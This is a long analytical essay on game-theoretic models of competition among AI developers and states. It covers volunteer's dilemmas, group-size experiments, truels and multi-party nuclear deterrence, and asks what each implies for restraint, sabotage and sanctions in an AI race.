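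In the threshold game at *k* = 1, where the world can tolerate only one racer, moving from two developers to ten lowers the chance of disaster from 1 percent to 0.6 percent if *g*/*L* is 0.1. At the same *g*/*L*, the move raises the chance from 1 percent to 7.7 percent when a single developer's restraint is enough to prevent disaster. A forecaster therefore needs to know how many developers have to hold back to say how the number of players affects the danger.

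*Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie and Franzen, 1998) discusses the awkward fact that a player who randomizes in this equilibrium expects exactly *U* − *K*, the same as one who simply acts. Nobody gains by departing from the equilibrium, but nobody has a positive reason to follow it either. Under the game theorist John Harsanyi's theory, each player should act for certain. If everyone did, the good would certainly be provided, but all except one of the contributions would be wasted.

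Weesie and Franzen model a volunteer's dilemma in which the volunteers split the cost. In a very large group, with a cost of a fifth of the benefit, sharing lowers the predicted chance that nobody acts from 20 percent to about 7 percent. They tested the idea with a questionnaire mailed to students at Berne University, using groups of 2, 4 and 8 and costs of 40 or 80 points against a benefit of 100. Sharing raised volunteering among the 465 respondents, although the exact rates fitted the formula badly. Sharing helps only if the good is worth its full cost to a single person. Hovi gives the example of a lighthouse that costs more than any single fisherman would gain from it. No fisherman would pay for it alone, and none has reason to contribute once another has, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

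### Real groups volunteer more than the formula predicts

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, tested both of Diekmann's predictions. As he predicted, people volunteered less often in larger groups. But groups in which nobody volunteered became rarer as size increased, whereas he predicted they would become more common. The experiment used groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12 and ran for 20 rounds, according to Kopányi-Peuker (2018), who reports a larger test of her own in *Yes, I'll do it*.

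Goeree and colleagues explain the result with quantal response equilibrium, a version of Nash equilibrium in which players choose better options more often than worse ones but sometimes err, and allow for one another's errors. In a large group, even occasional errors can make it much less likely that nobody volunteers. If each person in a group of forty volunteers at least 15 percent of the time, the chance that nobody does is at most about 0.15 percent. The Nash equilibrium formula gives about 20 percent when volunteering costs a fifth of the benefit.

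Kopányi-Peuker had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia each make a single decision, so they could not learn or build a reputation. If anyone in the group volunteered, each member received 10 euros, and volunteers paid either 5 or 8 euros. The predicted rates below come from Diekmann's formula.

| Group size | Volunteered at cost 5 | Predicted | Volunteered at cost 8 | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
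| 3 | 31% | 29% | 20% | 11% |
| 15 | 20% | 5% | 11% | 2% |
| 39 | 23% | 2% | 23% | 1% |
| About 100 | 21% | 1% | 18% | under 1% |

Volunteering did not fall steadily with group size. The higher cost made a significant difference only in groups of three, where 67 percent of groups had a volunteer at the lower cost and 41 percent at the higher. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer. In the largest low-cost group, about 22 of 103 people paid to volunteer when one would have been enough, yet participants still earned more on average than they would have in equilibrium. The finding that large groups always succeed is based on very few groups, with only one of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost, though the individual volunteering rates are based on many people.

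In Kopányi-Peuker's questionnaire after the experiment, volunteers agreed more strongly that they wanted to secure some earnings for themselves than that they wanted to make everyone better off. Most of those who abstained said they expected others to volunteer. People with a background in economics volunteered less, which accounted for most of the difference between the two cities. This is a reason for caution in applying the rates to company executives, who may have had similar training.

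Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, trace the excess volunteering to people they call "let-me-do-it" types, who volunteer immediately. In their experiment, everyone in a group of two to eight received $10 except one unlucky member. Anyone else could volunteer to give up $1 or $4, and the unlucky member would then end up with as much as the volunteer. People had 30 seconds to come forward, and only the first volunteer paid. Someone who cares only that the unlucky member gets help should wait until the last moment, but between 15 and 36 percent volunteered at the first possible instant, depending on the cost and on whether the experimenters announced donors' names. When only one person could help, about a fifth refused at a cost of $1 and two fifths at $4.

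People of this kind rescue a large group when one volunteer is enough. If each person has a 15 percent chance of being a let-me-do-it type, the chance that a group includes at least one is 80 percent with ten people and over 99 percent with forty. Bergstrom and colleagues add that such people cannot solve a problem that needs widespread participation. The threshold game with *k* = 1 is such a problem, and its outcome depends on the developers who refuse to hold back. If each developer has a 20 percent chance of being one that races even when its own restraint would avert the disaster, the chance of having two or more of them is 10 percent among three developers and 62 percent among ten. In the mixed equilibrium, more players brought slightly less danger, but that result depended on every developer weighing the disaster in the same way.

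These experiments therefore support optimism about AI only for tasks that a single developer can complete for everyone, such as publishing a warning about a dangerous technique. Kopányi-Peuker points out that contributing is riskier when a good needs several contributors, because one person can no longer secure the benefit. She also mentions an earlier study by Murnighan and colleagues in which people volunteered more when a scenario called for more volunteers, but those choices were hypothetical and had no monetary consequences.

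### Why group size cuts both ways

In the linear game nobody is ever pivotal, so the arithmetic of the threshold game does not apply. Some experiments on such games have found that larger groups cooperate more, and others that they cooperate less or about the same. Barcelo and Capraro (2015), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, showed that the direction can depend on how the benefit changes as the group grows. They recruited American workers on an online labour market, with between 62 and 78 people in each version, and each person decided once.

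In one game, people received 10 cents each and could put any of it into a pool. Each cent in the pool paid half a cent to every member. Contributing all 10 cents cost a person 5 cents net in a group of any size, but if everyone contributed everything, each ended with 20 cents in a group of four and $2 in a group of forty. The average contribution rose from 3.9 cents in groups of four to 6.9 cents in groups of forty. In the other game, a person could give up 10 cents to create 30 cents for the other players to share. Full cooperation paid everyone 30 cents whether the group had two members or eleven, and the share of people who cooperated fell from 41 percent in pairs to 26 percent in groups of eleven.

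A follow-up, *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II* (Capraro and Barcelo, 2015), combined the two patterns. Each cooperator gave up 10 cents and added 5 cents to everyone's payment, but cooperators beyond the tenth added nothing. Among 1,195 people in groups of twelve sizes from 3 to 100, cooperation rose by about 1.9 percentage points for each extra member up to groups of 15, then declined by about 0.2 points for each extra member. The evidence for a peak is weaker than these slopes suggest. Capraro and Barcelo placed the turning point at 15 because cooperation was highest there in the same data, and a simple quadratic curve showed no significant relationship.

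Another one-shot study, *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes*, compared groups of 4, 20 and 40. When the temptation to keep one's money grew with the size of the group, groups of 20 cooperated less but groups of 40 did not. So payoffs do not fully determine how group size affects cooperation, at least at the sizes and stakes researchers can afford.

For AI, the answer again depends on how much risk each developer adds. If each new developer adds a separate chance of catastrophe, then restraint by all of them removes more danger as their number grows, while the effect of one developer's restraint stays the same. The pool game describes this case, and its results suggest that restraint need not collapse as the field grows. If the total risk is fixed and divided among more developers, each one's restraint removes less risk, though the developer gives up just as much. The sharing game, in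 which cooperation falls as the group grows, is then the better guide.

### Two teams of two are not four players

The number of players can also be misleading when they belong to teams. *Cooperation in Intergroup, N-Person, and Two-Person Games of Chicken* (Bornstein, Budescu and Zamir, 1997) compared three versions of chicken: two individuals, a single group of four, and two teams of two. In the team version, a team won if it competed while the other yielded, and both its members received the prize whether or not they had helped to win it. If both teams competed, the outcome was disastrous for all four players. Participants played repeatedly and could signal their intentions before each round.

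The teams were more competitive than the players in either of the other games and earned less as a result. In an earlier version of the paper, Bornstein and colleagues (1996) argued that most of this difference came from the structure of the team contest, not the number of players, because the four-person game posed a coordination problem of the same size and people handled it considerably better. A player in the single group who yields helps everyone, whereas a player on a team who yields may give the prize to the other side at a teammate's expense.

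The difference is more striking because the players could learn and signal over many rounds, which should have made coordination easier. The difference would matter for a forecast about six AI companies, four American and two Chinese, if their managers or governments regard winning as a national benefit. In that case, the six-player threshold game would be the wrong model, and six independent companies with the same technology could be easier to restrain than the two national teams.

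## Who is attacked first and who survives: the truel

In the threshold game and the linear game, a developer that races affects all the others at once, but whoever uses sabotage or sanctions has to pick a target. The simplest model of that choice is the truel, a duel among three people who each want to be the last one standing. It began as a puzzle. According to Toral and Amengual's *Distribution of winners in truel games*, the first known version is in a 1946 compendium, and the economist Martin Shubik coined the name in the 1960s. The truel is famous for the result that the worst shot can be the most likely to survive, though this depends heavily on the rules.

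### A truel worked backwards

Player A always hits, B hits two times in three and C hits one time in three. C shoots first, then B, then A, and the order repeats among the survivors until one is left. Everyone knows the accuracies, has unlimited bullets and may miss on purpose. Winning is worth 1 and dying is worth 0.

Backward reasoning starts with the duels that follow the first death. Suppose the player about to shoot hits with probability *x* and the opponent with probability *y*. The shooter wins at once with probability *x*, and if both miss they are back where they started. Ferguson, in *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, solves this for the shooter's chance of winning:

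*x* / (*x* + *y* − *xy*)

If C shoots first, it beats B with probability 3/7 and A with probability 1/3. If B shoots first, C's chance against B drops to 1/7, and if A shoots first, C has no chance against A.

Suppose all three are alive when A's turn comes. A will kill whichever rival it aims at, and the other will then shoot at A. A would rather face C, who misses more often, so it shoots B. B can foresee that it will die on A's next shot if it passes, shoots at C or misses A, so its only chance of surviving is to aim at A.

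C, who moves before either of them, has three options:

| C's first shot | C's chance if it hits | C's chance if it misses | C's chance overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into the air | – | 25/63 | 25/63 (40%) |
| At A | 1/7 | 25/63 | 59/189 (31%) |
| At B | 0 | 25/63 | 50/189 (26%) |

B next kills A with probability 2/3, and C then has the first shot in a duel with B, which C wins with probability 3/7. Otherwise A kills B, and C has the first shot against A and wins with probability 1/3. C's overall chance of surviving is therefore 2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63. B's chance is 24/63 and A's is 14/63.

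C, the weakest player, does best to pass because a successful shot gives the next turn to the other survivor. Aiming at B is especially bad. Dorraki, Allison and Abbott (2019) point out in *Truels and strategies for survival* that when the strongest player never misses, the weakest does exactly as well by shooting at itself as by shooting at B.

### When the weakest should shoot after all

Ferguson states that in a truel with a fixed order the weakest player always fires into the ground until one rival is dead. This is true in his own example, but not in general. Toral and Amengual reproduce a condition found by the mathematician D. Marc Kilgour, who worked out the equilibria of several kinds of truel in the 1970s. If the strongest player never misses and the other two hit with probabilities *b* and *c*, the weakest should pass when

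*b* > (1 − *b*)² × (1 − *c*)

and should otherwise shoot at the strongest. Whenever *b* is above about 38 percent, passing is best whatever *c* is.

Suppose instead that B hits only 20 percent of the time and C only 10 percent. If C passes, B will probably miss A, and C will then have only a 10 percent chance of hitting A, who never misses. Passing gives C a 15.1 percent chance of winning, and shooting at A gives it 16.5 percent. Even when C shoots at A, A wins 65 percent of the time. When two players are both much weaker than the third, they can do little to stop it, and the weakest can't rely on the middle player to eliminate it.

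### How the rules change the answer

The table keeps the accuracies at 1, 2/3 and 1/3 and changes only the rules.

| Rules | A (always hits) | B (2/3) | C (1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C first, then B, then A; passing allowed | 22% | 38% | 40% |
| The same order; passing forbidden | 15% | 54% | 31% |
| A shoots first | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Next shooter drawn at random | 37.5% | 33% | 29% |
| All fire at once; passing forbidden | 15% | 0% | 78% |

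C is the most likely survivor in two rows and A in two others. If A shoots first, it kills B. C then gets one shot at A, and if C misses, A kills C.

With random turns, C no longer earns the first shot in the next duel by passing, so it joins B in aiming at A. Toral and Amengual show that in equilibrium each player then aims at its strongest rival. A is the first to die with probability (*b* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + *c*), where *a* is A's own accuracy. Otherwise B dies first, and A goes on to beat C with probability *a*/(*a* + *c*). Multiplying out, A's chance of winning is

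*a*² / ((*a* + *c*)(*a* + *b* + *c*))

and C's is *c*(*c* + 2*a*) over the same denominator. C therefore does better than A only if its accuracy is more than about 41 percent of A's. In the table it is 33 percent, so A stays ahead. With accuracies of 1, 0.8 and 0.5 the order turns upside down, and the chances are 29, 35 and 36 percent.

When everyone fires at once, A and B shoot at each other and C shoots at A. B dies in the first round whatever it does, but the table assumes that it still aims at A. Nobody survives in the remaining 7 percent of cases. Kilgour (1971), in *The simultaneous truel*, found that in many such games the only equilibrium gives the worst shot the best chance of survival.

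To see how accurate winners tend to be across all possible truels, Toral and Amengual drew the three players' accuracies at random between 0 and 1. With random turns, the best shots win most often. With a fixed order in which the weakest goes first, the most common winners have an accuracy of about 0.57, so that rule favours middling shots. "Survival of the weakest" is possible, but the worst shots are not the most common winners under either rule.

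### Who the others aim at

In *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, Amengual and Toral calculated each player's chances for every combination of targets in a truel with random turns, again with accuracies of 1, 0.8 and 0.5. They found that each player does better by aiming at its stronger rival, whatever the other two do. The benefit is small for the weakest player, C, who gains only about one percentage point by aiming at A instead of B when A and B are aiming at each other.

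The strongest player's chance of winning depends heavily on whom the others shoot at. That player, A, wins 63 percent of the time if B and C shoot at each other, but 29 percent if both shoot at A.

The best shot fares worse as players are added. Suppose a player who never misses faces rivals who each hit half the time and all aim at it, with the next shooter drawn at random. The chance that it dies before firing is 50 percent with two rivals and 82 percent with nine. When Amengual and Toral simulated truel-like contests among four players of random accuracy, those who died first tended to be the best shots. The biologist Archetti has used duels among many players to explain why competitors in natural populations still differ so much in skill.

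Players who foresee this may prefer not to be the strongest. Ferguson lets three players choose their accuracy one after another, each seeing the earlier choices, before they fight a truel with random turns. In equilibrium the first player chooses 0.5, the second chooses 1 and the third chooses just under 0.5. Their chances of winning are 1/4, 1/3 and 5/12. The third player could have chosen almost perfect accuracy but does slightly better without it. When Ferguson changes the rules so that the weakest shoots first and the strongest last, the players choose about 0.20, 0.47 and 1. The perfect shot then wins most often, at 42 percent, because the other two have chosen to be poor shots.

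### An equilibrium that favours the strongest

All the results above assume that a player's choice depends only on who is alive and whose turn it is. If players can also respond to what happened earlier, the same truel can have a very different subgame-perfect equilibrium.

Suppose A always hits, B hits 90 percent of the time and C hits 80 percent of the time. B shoots first, then A, then C. If three players pass in a row, the game ends and everyone gets 0. In the familiar equilibrium, A and B aim at each other, and C passes while both are alive. C wins 81 percent of the time, B 17 percent and A 2 percent.

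In the other equilibrium, B and A both pass. If C also passed, the game would end and C would get nothing, so C shoots, aiming at B 82 percent of the time and at A 18 percent. Hitting B leaves C facing A, a perfect shot whose turn is next. But if C aims at B and misses, B responds by shooting at A 45 percent of the time, which may give C the first shot in a duel. If C aims at A and misses, B passes again. These responses make the two targets equally attractive to C. A is willing to pass because C usually shoots at B. A wins 75 percent of the time, B 17 percent and C 8 percent.

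The equilibrium relies on the assumption that B may treat C differently depending on whom C last shot at. Otherwise, B could not reward C for aiming at B, and C would never do so. The equilibrium also requires that players get nothing if everyone passes. If C got even a tenth of the prize in that case, it would pass too.

B has the same chance of winning in both equilibria, so it has no reason to steer the others towards either. The strongest player's chance of winning can therefore be 2 percent or 75 percent with the same players, accuracies and order of play. A forecaster needs to know whether the players expect the two strongest to fight each other or to wait for the weakest to act.

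### When all three hold their fire

In the truels described so far, only the last survivor wins anything. If players instead care only about staying alive and may pass, holding fire is an equilibrium because everyone is certain to survive. In Kilgour's simultaneous truel, players care only about their own survival but cannot pass.

Between these extremes are players who want both to live and to have fewer rivals. In the truel with accuracies of 1, 2/3 and 1/3 for A, B and C, suppose that each player values peace at *v* and winning alone at 1, and that any shot starts a fight to the end. C would gain by shooting only if *v* were below 0.31, and B only if it were below 0.38. A can kill B on its turn and then has a two-thirds chance of winning, so it holds fire only if *v* is at least 0.67. An equal share of the prize, 1/3 each, would therefore deter only C. The strongest player is the hardest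 to keep peaceful, even though it has the worst prospects if the others start the fight before its turn.

Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000), in *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, studied players who never miss. Each player wants above all to survive, then wants as few rivals as possible to survive, and if one rival must survive, prefers one of them to the other. The truel lasts for a fixed number of rounds, which the players know in advance. No version has an equilibrium in which everyone holds fire throughout, because a player who shoots in the last round cannot suffer for it later, and the others, expecting this, shoot earlier.

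The players in these games are equally skilled, so who survives depends on who each player's worst enemy is. If one player is nobody's worst enemy, that player is the sole survivor of a truel in which the players take turns for two or more rounds, because the other two target each other first.

The result changes when there is no known last round. Suppose players who never miss take turns indefinitely. If player 1 shoots player 2, player 3 has the next turn and shoots player 1. Whoever shoots first is the next to die, so holding fire becomes an equilibrium. The third player deters the first shot even if it doesn't care about the victim. Dorraki and colleagues cite earlier work that takes this difference to suggest that people behave more responsibly towards one another when the future seems indefinite.

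Bossert and colleagues also analysed their truels with *cooperative* game theory, which assumes that players can make binding agreements. They looked for outcomes in the *core*, meaning outcomes that no player or group can reject because it can secure something better for all its members. There are two versions of the core, depending on whether the group must be able to guarantee the better result whatever the outsiders do, or whether it is enough that the outsiders cannot prevent it. The number of survivors often differs between the two approaches:

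| Truel among players who never miss | Survivors in equilibrium | Survivors in the core |
|---|---|---|
| Taking turns, one round | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Taking turns, several rounds | 1 | 1, or the core is empty |
| All firing at once, one round | 0 or 1 | 3 (or 1, in one version) |
| All firing at once, several rounds | 0 | 3 (or 1, in one version) |

Universal survival is in the core when everyone fires at once. Two players who plot to kill the third cannot guarantee that both will live, because the victim may shoot one of them in the same round. When players take turns, the two who move first can kill the third before it can strike back, so universal survival is not in the core.

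Using the core means assuming that somebody enforces the agreement, and Bossert and colleagues accept that without enforcement each player is tempted to break it. But they argue that restraint is plausible when players fire simultaneously over several rounds. A player who breaks the agreement alone kills one rival but then faces the other in a duel, in which both die. This argument is persuasive except in the last round, when no duel can follow.

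### What people do in a truel

The clearest tests that I can set beside this theory are laboratory games from around 1970, in which players lost points instead of their lives. In Cole (1970), in *Uelative Conflict*,

Twenty-four male students at Michigan State University played in eight fixed groups of three. Each player began with 20 points. On every turn, all three secretly chose whom to attack, and each attack removed a set number of points. A sole survivor won 100 points, and if nobody survived, nobody won. Every six hours of play, the top scorer in each group received double pay.

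Cole varied how much damage the players could do. If everyone attacks the stronger of its two rivals, the game has these outcomes:

| Damage per attack (strongest / middle / weakest) | Sole survivor |
|---|---|
| 7 / 6 / 5 | Weakest |
| 8 / 6 / 4 | Weakest |
| 9 / 6 / 3 | Weakest |
| 10 / 6 / 2 | Nobody |
| 11 / 6 / 1 | Strongest |

The strongest player's advantage must be very large to outweigh the danger of being attacked by both rivals. In *Development and Test of a Model of Conflict in a Truel* (Hartman, 1970), each of the two weaker players quite consistently attacked the stronger of its two rivals, as the theory predicts, but the strongest player did so only under some distributions of power.

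Survival matched the theory less closely. Cole reports that in his earlier experiments people attacked the stronger rival more often than the weaker one, but the weakest player did not have the best chance of surviving. A fairly small departure from the theory could explain this. In a truel with random turns and accuracies of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, the weakest player is more likely to survive than the strongest only if everyone picks the stronger rival at least seven times in eight. If they do so three times in four, they still clearly favor attacking the stronger rival, but the strongest player remains the most likely to survive.

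Cole then let players pass. If all the survivors passed three times in a row, the game ended and they shared the 100 points in proportion to the points they had left. The option did not reduce conflict. Cole blamed the restricted communication and the need to trust every opponent. The pay scheme may also have contributed, since only one player in each group got the bonus, as may the hundreds of games the players had already played without the option. When Cole allowed alliances, players tended to form them if the rules made them binding and to play alone if a partner could break its word.

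An earlier experiment by Willis and Long, which Cole describes, produced much more restraint. Their players were equally strong, could destroy a rival with one attack and could retaliate. Once everyone had passed twice in a row, they nearly always kept passing until the game ended, but if somebody attacked, nearly everyone was wiped out. This fits the argument that shooting first is suicidal when players never miss. In Cole's game an attack did only partial damage, so a player could gain by striking first.

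Dorraki and colleagues simulated a million truels for each combination of accuracies. They had the two stronger players always shoot at each other and varied what the weakest did. The weakest player was the most likely to win over a much wider range of accuracies when it passed than when it shot at the strongest, and over only a narrow range when it chose a target at random. These simulations confirm the arithmetic, but they cannot show whether people would play this way.

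### A leading developer and its laggards

Applied to AI developers, the truel predicts that laggards will attack the leader, that the leader will attack its closest rival, and that the weakest will often stay out of the fight and gain by doing so. A small lead would then be dangerous, so a developer might hide its progress or stay just behind the leader, but a very large lead would be safe. The prediction about targets is the most reliable of these, and much stronger than the prediction about who wins, because it holds under most of the rules above and roughly matches what people did in the laboratory.

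The strongest player in a truel is the one with the best aim, but the leader in AI research may not be the best saboteur. A government with mediocre AI laboratories and excellent hackers would be behind in the race yet the strongest player in the truel. The other two players might then have to decide which kind of strength worries them more.

A truel is a poor model of sabotage partly because shooting is free, whereas sabotage takes money and skill and may bring retaliation or legal trouble. Suppose that A has a 60 percent chance of winning a race, B 30 percent and C 10 percent, and that if an attack takes A out, B and C divide A's chance in proportion to their own. B's attacks succeed two times in three and C's one time in three. B's attack then gives B an expected gain of 30 percentage points, and C's gives C 5 points. If the drawbacks of attacking are equivalent to losing 10 points, B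 attacks and C does not. C still has an expected gain of 10 points from B's attack, twice that from its own, without those drawbacks. The weakest player stays out here too, but because another player will attack, as in the volunteer's dilemma, and not because of turn order.

Sabotage is also often reversible. A developer that loses a data centre can rebuild it, and stolen or corrupted files may have backups. If a successful attack only halves A's chance of winning, the value of attacking falls to 15 points for B and 2.5 for C. If B loses 20 points by attacking, it would attack when the damage is permanent but not when it is reversible. A also remains in the race and can strike back, unlike a dead player in a truel.

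Repeated partial attacks may also leave every player alive. Dorraki and colleagues cite a model of commercial competition in which firms that care enough about future profits concentrate on fighting their strongest opponent, until all the firms are about equally strong and still in business. The strongest player does better if an attack wins over the target's resources instead of destroying them. Amengual and Toral analysed a truel in which a hit converts the opponent to the shooter's opinion. With accuracies of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, the strongest player's opinion prevails 39 percent of the time and the weakest player's 23 percent, whereas the weakest player was the most likely to win the ordinary truel with random turns. A market leader that hires a damaged rival's engineers is closer to the truel with conversion.

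A truel also has no time limit. C can keep firing into the air because nobody wins until two players are dead. In a race to build a powerful AI system, the leader can win while its rivals wait, and waiting becomes riskier for them as the leader gets closer to finishing. This gives them a reason to attack early that the truel leaves out. Studying whether the leader can deter attacks from two possible challengers requires models in which players can threaten one another before anyone shoots.

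## Whether a threat holds with two challengers or several defenders

In a truel anyone may shoot anyone, but deterrence usually involves one player who wants to keep the status quo and others who want to change it. For example, a government might threaten to sanction any developer that races when two developers are tempted to. Whether one threat restrains both depends on how the challengers are connected. Zagare (2023), in *Double deterrence*, argues that the two-player theory still applies if the challengers pursue separate disputes or act as a single bloc. He builds a new game for the remaining case, in which Challenger 2 acts only if Challenger 1 has already upset the status quo.

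### The Double Deterrence Game

The game runs as follows:

1. Challenger 1 leaves things alone, which ends the game, or makes a demand.
2. After a demand, the Defender complies or defies.
3. If the Defender complies, Challenger 1 has won. Challenger 2 then stays quiet or makes its own demand, which the Defender can grant or fight.
4. If the Defender defies, Challenger 1 backs down, so that the Defender wins, or presses on into a conflict. In a conflict, Challenger 2 decides whether to join in.

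Every player prefers winning to losing, and Challenger 1 would rather leave things alone than fight. The players' types differ in what they would do at later steps.

| Player | Type | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | Staunch | Fight Challenger 1, even if Challenger 2 joins in, and fight Challenger 2's separate demand |
| | Semi-Staunch | Fight Challenger 1, but grant a separate demand from Challenger 2 |
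| | Semi-Submissive | Give in to Challenger 1 to avoid a fight, but fight Challenger 2's separate demand |
| | Submissive | Give in to either to avoid a fight |
| Challenger 1 | Determined | Press on if defied |
| | Hesitant | Back down if defied |
| | Cautious | Press on only if it expects Challenger 2 to join |
| Challenger 2 | Persistent and Opportunistic | Make its own demand even if that means a fight, and join a conflict |
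| | Restrained and Opportunistic | Make its own demand only if the Defender will grant it, and join a conflict |
| | Restrained and Reluctant | Make its own demand only if the Defender will grant it, and stay out of a conflict |

Four types of Defender and three types of each challenger make 36 games. Zagare leaves out a Challenger 2 that is both Persistent and Reluctant because a player willing to fight alone would probably also join a fight someone else started.

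In the one game he solves in detail, the Defender is Submissive, Challenger 1 is Hesitant, and Challenger 2 is Persistent and Opportunistic, the worst kind for the Defender. If the Defender complies with Challenger 1, Challenger 2 will also make a demand, because the Defender would grant it to avoid a fight. The Defender then loses to both. If the Defender defies instead, Challenger 1 backs down. The Defender therefore does better to defy, and Challenger 1, foreseeing this, makes no demand. Deterrence holds, as it did in the two-player game in which neither side's threat was credible.

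If Challenger 1 is Cautious instead and nothing else changes, it presses on when the Defender defies it, because it expects Challenger 2 to join. The Defender complies to avoid a war with both, its worst outcome, so Challenger 1 makes its demand and both challengers win. If Challenger 2 were Reluctant, Challenger 1 would have to fight alone. It would back down if defied, so it would not make the demand. Whether Challenger 1 is deterred therefore depends on whether Challenger 2 would join a war, even though no war occurs in either case.

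Deterrence holds in 26 of the 36 games when they are solved this way. It always holds when the Defender is Staunch or Semi-Staunch (18 games), and it also always holds when Challenger 1 is Hesitant. It fails in the six games in which a Determined Challenger 1 faces a Submissive or Semi-Submissive Defender, regardless of Challenger 2's type. The other four failures occur when a Cautious Challenger 1 faces one of those two Defender types and Challenger 2 is Opportunistic. Zagare concludes that the Defender should concentrate on Challenger 1, since Challenger 2 never gets a chance to act if Challenger 1 is deterred.

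### A defender that can fight only one war

Zagare's advice depends on the assumption that Staunch and Semi-Staunch Defenders would rather fight both challengers at once than let Challenger 1 win. He flags this assumption and leaves it for further study. Many real defenders would fight one opponent but not two.

Suppose the Defender prefers war with Challenger 1 to giving in, but prefers giving in to war with both challengers. If Challenger 1 is Determined and Challenger 2 is Reluctant, the Defender would fight, so deterrence holds. If Challenger 2 is Opportunistic instead, defiance would bring war with both, so the Defender gives in and deterrence fails. Both results are the same if Challenger 1 is Cautious. For this Defender, Challenger 2's type decides the outcome unless Challenger 1 is Hesitant. A government with the money or political support to enforce sanctions against only one developer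 is in this position, and should worry about the second developer as much as the first.

Limited resources also weaken Zagare's claim that separate disputes need no new theory. He argues that a defender able to deter the harder challenger can deter the easier one too, and that independent disputes would rarely break out together. But a challenger that sees the defender busy elsewhere has a reason to act then, so the disputes are no longer independent. Astorino-Courtois (2021), in *Strategy and Planning for Diterrence and Triterrence*, a report for the American nuclear command, therefore says that a defender in two separate conflicts must also keep its opponents from coordinating. She reports that Zagare suspects most conflicts involving the United States, Russia and China would be separate disputes. If so, the Double Deterrence Game fits fewer of them than its subject suggests.

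### When nobody knows the others' types

With full information, Challenger 1 and the Defender never fight each other in Zagare's game, because whichever would lose gives way in advance. Uncertainty makes war possible. Zagare first studies uncertainty without Challenger 2, and the outcome then depends on how likely the Defender is to be Staunch. If this is likely enough, Challenger 1 makes no demand. At intermediate probabilities, Challenger 1 makes a demand only if it is Determined, so war breaks out when a Determined Challenger 1 faces a Staunch Defender. If the Defender is probably Submissive and Challenger 1 is probably Hesitant, Challenger 1 sometimes bluffs, but the status quo usually survives. If Challenger 1 is instead probably Determined, it always makes a demand and usually wins.

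Below the level that guarantees deterrence, there can also be an equilibrium in which even a Submissive Defender would resist because it expects the challenger to back down. A forecaster can't rely on this equilibrium, because one of the worse equilibria always exists alongside it.

When Zagare brings Challenger 2 back, it matters mainly at middling levels of credibility, and only if Challenger 1 is Cautious. A numerical example shows why. Suppose that for a Cautious Challenger 1 the status quo is worth 0, winning 1, backing down −3, fighting alongside Challenger 2 −1, and fighting alone −6. It presses on if it thinks Challenger 2 is more than 60 percent likely to join. If a Submissive Defender always gives in, making a demand is worth:

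| Chance that the Defender would fight | Challenger 2 is 90% likely to join | Challenger 2 is 20% likely to join |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 30% | **0.25** | **−0.2** |
| 60% | −0.5 | −1.4 |

Challenger 1 makes the demand if the figure is above 0. It makes the demand of a weak Defender and is deterred by a strong one, whatever Challenger 2 is likely to do. Challenger 2's likely behaviour changes the decision only in between, from 25 to 40 percent in this example. Zagare expects this danger zone to appear just before or just after a rising challenger catches up with the Defender.

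### Can three nuclear powers deter one another?

The Double Deterrence Game has one defender, but among three nuclear powers, each may have to deter the other two. In *Deterrence Among Three to Twelve Nuclear Powers*, Cioffi-Revilla (2024) claims that no levels of armament can make deterrence stable among three or more adversaries unless they form two alliances, which makes the problem two-sided again. He proposes a security regime that combines military and diplomatic measures to reduce the instability.

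Whether such a claim is true depends on what each state needs in order to feel secure. Suppose each wants at least as many warheads as its two rivals together, in case they combine. With arsenals of *a*, *b* and *c*, that means

*a* ≥ *b* + *c*,  *b* ≥ *a* + *c*,  *c* ≥ *a* + *b*

Adding the three conditions gives *a* + *b* + *c* ≥ 2(*a* + *b* + *c*), which is possible only if nobody has any warheads. Astorino-Courtois makes the related point that any two of three peers should be able to deter the third, and that a state can escape that position only by joining a coalition or by outmatching the other two combined, which she calls a recipe for an arms race. The Atlantic Council's *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023) reports a Pentagon projection that China will have at least 1,500 warheads by 2035, while the New START treaty held the United States and Russia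 to 1,550 deployed warheads each. To match both rivals combined, the United States would need 3,050. Russia would then need 4,550 to match the United States and China, and the United States would in turn need 6,050. Lowther and Cimbala note that New START expired in February 2026, so it no longer prevents the first of these increases.

Suppose instead that each state only needs enough warheads to survive an attack and hit 200 targets in each rival. If 40 percent of its warheads would survive, it needs 1,000. If a joint attack by both rivals would leave only 20 percent, it needs 2,000. All three states can have either number at the same time. Stable levels disappear only if the surviving share keeps falling as fast as the rivals' arsenals grow, and warheads that attackers cannot find, such as those on submarines, prevent that. Cioffi-Revilla credits guaranteed retaliation with part of the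 stability between two powers. A proof that stability is impossible among three powers has to show why guaranteed retaliation would stop working, and the parity argument does not.

The exception for two alliances is doubtful too, because alliances can change. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2014) models many countries of arbitrary strength and finds that nuclear weapons alone do not make any non-empty network of alliances stable. Explaining why stable alliances exist requires adding trade or some other consideration to the model. Air University's *Asymmetric Core* similarly claims that regional nuclear states empty the core for coalitions among three major powers, making simultaneous global stability mathematically impossible. An empty core means that some group could always gain by rearranging itself, but this need not lead to war. If three people divide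 a prize by majority vote, any two can always outvote the third and take the third's share, so the core is empty, but they may never fight.

In the 1990s, military analysts built a more detailed model of three armed sides and one unarmed side, described by sixteen numbers for resources and losses. They worked out who would gain from each of twelve possible wars. In six the armed sides act separately, and in the other six two of them combine against the third. From these results they derived each side's incentive to strike and its incentive to preempt an attack it expects. Among other cases, they applied the model to the forces projected under START II, an American-Russian arms treaty, and beyond it, with a larger Chinese arsenal. Stability in this model is a matter of degree, so the analysts could ask which forces increase or reduce it.

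Their most robust result was that, with two large sides and one small one, missile defences stabilise when they are large compared with the small side's arsenal but small compared with the other large side's. For example, a shield that stops 200 warheads blocks an entire attack by a side with 200 but lets 1,300 through from a side with 1,500. The two large sides can still deter each other, and neither has to fear the small one.

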